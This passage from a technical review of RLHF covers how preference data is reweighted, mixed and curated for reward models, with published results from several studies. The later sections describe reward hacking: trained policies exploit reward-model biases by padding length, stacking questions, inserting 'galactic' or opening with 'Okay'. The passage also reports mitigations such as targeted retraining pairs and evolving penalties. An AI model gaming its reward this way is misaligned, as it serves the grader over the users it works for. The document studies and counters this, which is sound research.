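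Here π_start is the model that wrote the pair and π_now is the current policy. If π_now is half as likely as π_start to write the chosen fridge summary and a tenth as likely to write the rejected one, the pair's weight is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. With unlimited data, this weighting gives the reward model that best fits labels on the current policy's responses, without any new labels.

Long responses make these weights extremely uneven, so a handful of pairs could determine the result. The researchers therefore raised each weight to the power 0.001, which made the correction much milder than the formula suggests. A weight of 0.05 becomes 0.997. Even a pair that the current policy is 10⁸⁷ times less likely to write still gets a weight of about 0.82, leaving aside another adjustment that mainly limits large weights.

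Tests of the method used a gold reward model as the judge. On Reddit summaries, a policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% under ordinary PPO. A 6.9-billion-parameter policy reached 79.8%, compared with 64.9% for a similar algorithm without the correction. The gains on a chatbot task were smaller, about 3 points for each of two models.

Much of the improvement came from changing the KL penalty rather than from reweighting labels. Each time the team retrained the reward model, they also changed the penalty to measure distance from the current policy instead of the starting model. In a separate comparison with one random seed, PPO scored 59.6%. Changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, and adding the reweighted reward models raised it to 68.6% or 71.7%, depending on the number of training stages. The penalty change alone therefore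 produced about two thirds of the largest gain. A weaker penalty throughout training also helped, but less than the full method.

Meta could apply this method to its own earlier batches if it still had the models that generated the responses, but not to StackExchange, because nobody knows the probability that a forum user would write a given answer. Strong weighting would also bring back the readability problem from the hybrid-learning example, because pairs with garbled summaries would get very little weight.

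*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also keeps the old preference data. Its method starts with a reward model trained on older responses and keeps adapting it to the current policy's responses during PPO. The resulting policy learned faster and scored better on a separate test set than one trained against an unchanged reward model. Like reweighting, this method addresses distribution shift in the responses but not changes in what labellers want.

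For changing preferences, age is a more natural basis for weighting. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, multiply the DPO loss on each pair by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present time step, t is the step when someone labelled the pair and γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a developer has six equal batches and sets γ at 0.8. The newest batch gets 27% of the total weight instead of 17%, and the oldest gets 9%. With γ close to 1, this becomes ordinary DPO on all the pairs.

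Son and colleagues simulated changing preferences in several ways, such as switching from one labelling reward model to another partway through a dataset, either suddenly or gradually. Their method did much better than ordinary DPO when preferences changed and matched it when they didn't. This suggests that modestly discounting older labels is a low-risk precaution for a developer whose guidelines have changed.

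Still, a label's age is only a rough guide to whether it is out of date. A new rule about medical advice may make some labels from last month obsolete without affecting older labels on poetry. A developer that knows which guideline changed would do better to relabel or remove the affected pairs and keep the rest.

### How later recipes handle earlier rounds

Some developers keep all the earlier pairs even for DPO. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published *RLHF Workflow*, an open recipe for iterative RLHF with public resources. They couldn't afford human labels, so they trained a reward model on public preference datasets and used it to label the policy's responses. Public data therefore determined which responses were labelled as preferred, but the policy trained only on responses from its own current and earlier versions.

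Their written algorithm allows for an initial set of offline pairs, but they started with none. In each of three iterations, the policy wrote several responses to each of 20,000 new prompts. The responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt formed a pair. DPO then trained on these pairs and those from earlier iterations, so the newest pairs would make up only about a third of the data in the final iteration.

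The resulting 8-billion-parameter model had a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 31.3%, compared with 22.5% for ordinary offline DPO and 10.2% before preference training. On Chat-Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, it scored 29.1, compared with 22.4 for offline DPO. These results don't show whether keeping the earlier pairs helped, because they don't include a run on the newest iteration alone.

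Dong and colleagues also continued training from the previous iteration's model instead of restarting from the fine-tuned one, which halved the training time. They saw no loss of performance, whereas continuing in the four-round simulation had brought overoptimisation back. They kept the original fine-tuned model as the reference for the KL penalty, which may have limited how far errors could build up.

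Their choice to keep old pairs is easier to defend than it would have been for Llama 3. One fixed reward model labelled every pair, so the labelling standard never changed, and the policy went through only three iterations. For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds with human annotators and made the prompts harder over time.

A more recent Meta project again divides the data by stage. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of a social chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which Meta developed from Llama 3.1 between January 2024 and September 2025. Meta trained the reward models on a consolidated collection of preference data, but rebuilt the fine-tuning set for every new version. It used the reward models to choose responses for this set from the most recent user conversations, to keep the set close to what the current policy would write.

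Meta changed some of its questions for annotators as the product gained features and new failures appeared. Throughout, it asked whether a response was a needless refusal and whether it repeated a stock phrase. Annotators also compared responses by how engaging they were. The questions that stayed the same may help explain why Meta saw no conflict between old and new batches.

Meta also excluded some comparisons based on how much the two responses differed in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to reward those features. A developer could apply the same filter to its old pairs to remove those most likely to teach a bias the policy could exploit, while keeping others of the same age.

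## Open reward models: what public mixtures do and do not fix

Developers of open reward models train mostly on public preference pairs and publish their data mixtures. Several teams have changed these mixtures and reported the results, though most measured benchmark accuracy and only a few trained a policy against the new reward model.

### 700,000 pairs or 80,000

Dong and colleagues assembled the RLHFlow mixture for their iterative recipe, taking about 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets. Like Llama 2's mixture, it includes Anthropic's pairs and SHP, but it has no StackExchange data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues note in *Skywork-Reward* (2024) that language models wrote about 90% of the RLHFlow mixture's responses, and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of its labels.

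Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI wanted a much smaller mixture. They started with about 378,000 pairs from seven other public datasets and cut them to about 80,000.

| Source | What the pairs compare | Who or what labelled them | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | Llama models' answers to prompts that the models also wrote | ArmoRM, a reward model | 59,539 |
| OffsetBias | Sound answers and polished answers with a specific error | GPT-4 | 8,504 |
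| HelpSteer2 | Answers from people and several language models | People | 7,221 |
| WildGuardMix | Refusals and compliant answers to adversarial prompts | People | 6,709 |

Magpie made up 93% of the starting pairs, enough to outweigh the other sources. Each Magpie pair consists of the responses that the reward model ArmoRM scored highest and lowest among five responses to a prompt. Liu and colleagues ranked the pairs by the average of those two scores. ArmoRM often scored the smallest Llama model's responses above those of larger models. They suspected that this was a bias, so they subtracted 0.1 from the smallest model's scores and 0.05 from those of one larger model. They then kept the top 30% of the mathematics pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and the top 10% of the rest. Half of the Magpie pairs they kept are about mathematics, and only 42 come from the smallest model.

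For WildGuardMix, the preferred response is a refusal if the prompt is harmful and a compliant answer if it is harmless. An early version of the reward model already ranked most of the ordinary pairs correctly, so the team dropped them. Adding all the adversarial pairs reduced general accuracy by more than it improved safety. The team therefore kept only the adversarial pairs that the early model had ranked correctly, which improved safety with almost no loss of general accuracy.

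Pairs that an early model already ranks correctly can still help train a new reward model, which has yet to learn them. The filter probably also removed mislabelled pairs. But it would also remove any correctly labelled pair that the early model got wrong, and those pairs are the most likely to correct an exploitable error.

The table gives scores on RewardBench in per cent. Chat Hard is the part of the benchmark with adversarial conversations.

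| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, Chat Hard | Gemma 2 27B, average | Gemma 2 27B, Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow, about 700,000 | 86.9 | 67.3 | 88.1 | 71.7 |
| Skywork before filtering, about 378,000 | 91.8 | 84.5 | 92.6 | 87.5 |
| Skywork after filtering, about 80,000 | 92.5 | 87.3 | 93.8 | 91.4 |

Most of the improvement came from using different sources, which raised the averages by 4.9 and 4.5 points. Filtering added only 0.7 and 1.2 points, though it removed nearly four fifths of the pairs. Liu and colleagues, however, summed up the results as quality over quantity.

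Much of the gain was on Chat Hard, where scores rose by about 20 points. OffsetBias may explain part of this, since its rejected answers look good but are wrong, much like those in an adversarial test. The curated models scored about 2 points lower than the RLHFlow models on ordinary chat.

Some of the discarded pairs were useful. After releasing the models, the team used several language models and manual checks to narrow the 80,000 pairs to 66,000, which raised the averages to 94.9% and 96.3%. Adding back 20,000 carefully chosen Magpie pairs raised them again, to 95.5% and 96.8%.

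Liu and colleagues did not release these improved models. They wanted to test them in policy training first, and said it was unclear whether the high scores reflected better rewards or overfitting to the benchmark.

About 5,400 prompts in the curated set matched prompts in RewardBench, which could have inflated the scores. When the team removed most of them and retrained, the averages rose slightly, to 93.1% and 94.3%. Training on the RLHFlow mixture, which had about 15,300 matching prompts, still gave lower scores. Copied prompts therefore don't explain Skywork's lead, but a developer can also fit a benchmark by choosing sources that resemble it.

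### Adding one source to another

The Skywork comparison changed the sources and the number of pairs at the same time. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler test in *OpenGenAlign*, keeping the original pairs and adding a new source.

The new data cover three tasks: answering questions from web pages, describing restaurants from structured data, and summarising news articles. For each prompt, two of 12 language models wrote responses, and OpenAI's o3 chose the better one by a majority of three judgements. The main criteria were invented facts and missing information. Human annotators agreed with o3 on 81% of a sample.

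The team trained one reward model on 50,000 random pairs from the RLHFlow mixture, and another on the same pairs plus 33,000 of their own. Both used Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives accuracy on held-out pairs from the three new tasks.

| Training pairs | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 general | 98.4 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.0 |
| 50,000 general and 33,000 new | 98.7 | 59.2 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 86.0 |

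Adding the new source raised accuracy by 12 points on its own tasks and didn't lower it elsewhere. A third model, trained only on the new pairs, scored 85.9% on the new source's tasks, so including the general pairs didn't lower accuracy there either. These figures support Meta's report of no negative transfer.

The mixed training set was two thirds larger, so the small gains in other areas may reflect its size. The Chat Hard score hardly changed. A reward model could learn little about adversarial conversations from long-context pairs. To improve that score, a developer would have needed data like OffsetBias.

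Curating data for one benchmark also did little for the new tasks. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.1% on RewardBench but 72.9% on the new tasks. The model trained on 50,000 random RLHFlow pairs, with the same base model, scored 85.4% on RewardBench and 74.0% on the new tasks. Skywork's data selection added nearly 8 points on RewardBench but apparently didn't help with long documents. A version of the Generalizable Reward Model, whose text loss is meant to help with unfamiliar responses, scored 73.6% on the new tasks. Of the eight existing reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the one that scored highest on the new tasks (78.1%) had the lowest RewardBench score.

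They also trained policies with PPO. With o3 as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained against their reward model beat its starting model 87.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for a policy trained against the best existing reward model. But o3 had also labelled the training pairs, so a policy that had learned to exploit o3's biases would also have scored higher on this test.

Nvidia trained the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) on 82,000 pairs. About 10,000 came from the public dataset HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from its public successor, HelpSteer3. Nvidia generated the rest, roughly 36,000. The team dropped HelpSteer3 pairs that annotators had rated about equal.

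Nvidia's published comparisons vary the base model but not the mixture, so they don't show how much the in-house pairs contributed. They do test an earlier stage of training on public forum data. Nvidia trained one reward model from WorldPM, Alibaba's forum-trained model, and another from the ordinary language model of the same size. The WorldPM version did better early on, but the ordinary one caught up and finished ahead on RewardBench, at 95.2% against 94.1%. Alibaba had measured a small gain from WorldPM with a similar number of pairs. The two companies used different fine-tuning data and tests, but their results suggest that a developer with 80,000 good pairs won't necessarily gain from the forum stage.

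### Changing how the pairs are built

In many public preference pairs, a reward model can easily predict which response was chosen without judging whether it answers the prompt. If the chosen response is the longer one in 80% of pairs, the model can be right 80% of the time by picking the longer response. Adding another dataset with the same pattern won't remove this shortcut.

Nvidia's in-house pairs were meant to remove one such shortcut. The stronger of two models normally writes the better response, so a reward model can learn to recognise the stronger model's style. To reverse this pattern, Nvidia had a language model rewrite each prompt to be slightly off topic, and gave the rewritten prompt to the stronger model. It then paired the response with a weaker model's answer to the original prompt, and labelled the weaker model's answer as better. In the fridge example, the stronger model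 might write polished advice for the tenant when the user had asked for a summary. Nvidia also tried asking strong models to write answers with subtle errors, but found that this didn't work.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, built new pairs from existing ones without any new labels. For each prompt, they borrowed the chosen and rejected responses from two other prompts picked at random. Together with the prompt's own two responses, this gives six responses and 14 comparisons besides the original. They labelled these by two rules:

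- A response written for the prompt beats a borrowed one. This covers eight comparisons.
- Two borrowed responses tie. This covers the other six.

Under these rules, even the summary that omits how long the fridge was broken beats a long and elegant summary of the gymnastics post. Two summaries of other posts tie, even if one is much longer or better formatted. Length and formatting therefore predict the label less well than before, so the reward model has to rely more on the prompt. The same applies to features that nobody thought to list, an advantage over correcting for length alone.

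With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, this raised RewardBench accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. Liu and colleagues then used DPO to train one policy with the ordinary reward model and another with the robust version. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 33.5% for the first policy and 52.5% for the second. Because of the length correction, longer answers are unlikely to explain this large gain.

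The method's borrowed responses are usually far off topic, so they can't teach a reward model to reject an answer that is on topic, well written and wrong. The original pairs also stay in the training set, with whatever bias they had. Because the policies were trained with DPO, the result doesn't show whether the robust reward model would stay reliable over thousands of PPO steps.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, also built pairs in which the label depends on context. They wanted models to adapt to each user's values, as described in a system message (text placed before the user's request). For each of about 66,000 requests, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three system messages and a response suited to each. They gave the reward model one system message at a time, with the response written for that message as the preferred one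 and a response written for another message as the rejected one.

Because the same model wrote both responses, their general polish reveals little about which is better. But pairs like these could teach the reward model a different shortcut, which is to favor responses that merely repeat the system message's wording. General helpfulness pairs could counteract this because they usually have no such message to repeat. Old public data would then be useful for lacking this pattern, even if they contain nothing else of interest.

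### Why accuracy can miss an exploit

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of responses, which may include very few of those that a policy learns to exploit.

Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a trick, such as a flattering opening, that makes the reward model overrate it by 3 points. All other responses receive equal, accurate scores. About one benchmark pair in 500 would contain the trick, so even if the reward model got every such pair wrong, its accuracy would fall by just 0.2 percentage points.

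Under a KL penalty, the best policy reweights these responses by exp(r/β), as in DPO. The trick's share of the policy's responses would rise from 0.1% to 29% with β at 0.5, and to 99% with β at 0.25. Two reward models that differ only in whether they have this flaw would look the same on the benchmark but produce very different policies.

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually led to poor policies, but that the highest-scoring model did not always lead to the best policy. Most good reward models now score above 90%, and the team thinks differences above that level matter less than whether a model has weaknesses a policy can exploit.

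They trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same 82,000 pairs. The smallest scored 92.0% on RewardBench, which would have been an excellent result a year or so earlier. Yet a policy trained against it raised its reward by writing longer responses, and its ArenaHard score dropped noticeably after a correction for style. The policy trained against the largest reward model did best. Its response length stayed much more stable, and it was about 3 percentage points more accurate on a mathematics competition than the policy trained against the smallest.

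RewardBench ranked the largest and smallest models correctly, so it has some use for choosing between them, but it didn't show how badly the smallest one would fail. All four models had trained on the same pairs, so the difference in robustness came from size. The team observed that smaller reward models gave more weight to style and less to overall quality. A developer with a small reward model may therefore be unable to prevent reward hacking by improving the mixture alone.

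With the small reward model, averaging the loss over whole responses and limiting extreme rewards also extended stable policy training from 350 steps to 950. The largest reward model needed neither of these changes nor a KL penalty.

Nvidia also found that policy training often became unstable or collapsed when it used prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data. A broader mixture might have prevented this, but Nvidia instead used only prompts from the preference dataset. It also left out mathematics and competitive programming, where programs can check the answers. In an early experiment, keeping the mathematics prompts had lowered the score on the competition test by 2%.

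### Retraining on known exploits

If reward hacking comes from particular biases, a developer could wait until a policy reveals them and then add pairs that correct them. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues tried this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), after watching policies exploit two reward models.

One reward model was public and trained on human preferences between short stories. As the policy trained against it for 200 steps, the reward kept rising, but the score on a separate creative writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The other reward model was for clinical counselling and was trained on about 30,000 private pairs based on psychologists' judgements. The policy trained against it peaked at 3.69 on a six-point counselling benchmark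 and then fell to 3.37, while the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Neither public preferences nor expert labels in a narrow field prevented reward hacking.

During a separate counselling run, a language model had listed 20 habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, such as asking several questions at once or explaining the science behind a breathing exercise. Baldo and colleagues used this list to build about 15,000 new pairs from the policy's own responses. In each pair, the preferred response showed none of the habits, and the rejected response to the same prompt showed at least one. They added the new pairs to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model.

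The reward model's test accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% before. A new policy still hacked it. The benchmark score rose at first, then fell as the reward kept climbing.

At least six of the 15 exploits the team listed for the new policy closely match earlier ones, though the team described the new set as mostly different. The repeats include stacked questions, offering the user a menu of options and restating what the user has just said, so the added pairs didn't fully remove even the biases they targeted. Some exploits were new, such as ending a conversation with a single word like "Night." Many of the original exploits made replies longer, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to overvalue short ones.

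This is strong evidence against expecting one round of targeted data to make a reward model safe to optimise. It is weaker evidence against using fresh human labels, because the new pairs contained none. The preferred responses had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model, so any bias missing from the list could have entered the new training set. If psychologists had compared the policy's responses, as crowdworkers did in Anthropic's online rounds, they might have noticed problems that the list left out.

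The team's own remedy leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects the reward during policy training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and can add a new habit to a list of penalties. A second language model checks every response against the list, and each habit it finds costs 0.5 points:

reward = r(x, y) − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the response

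With these penalties, the counselling policy finished at 3.80 instead of 3.37, and the writing policy at 60.5 instead of 54.8. The language model that proposed the penalties also judged the benchmarks, but the gaps were at least as large when two other judges rated the same counselling conversations. The penalties also improved results with the retrained reward model, where the extra pairs alone had not been enough. However, the method can penalise a habit only after the policy has started to show it, and checking every response adds computation to training.
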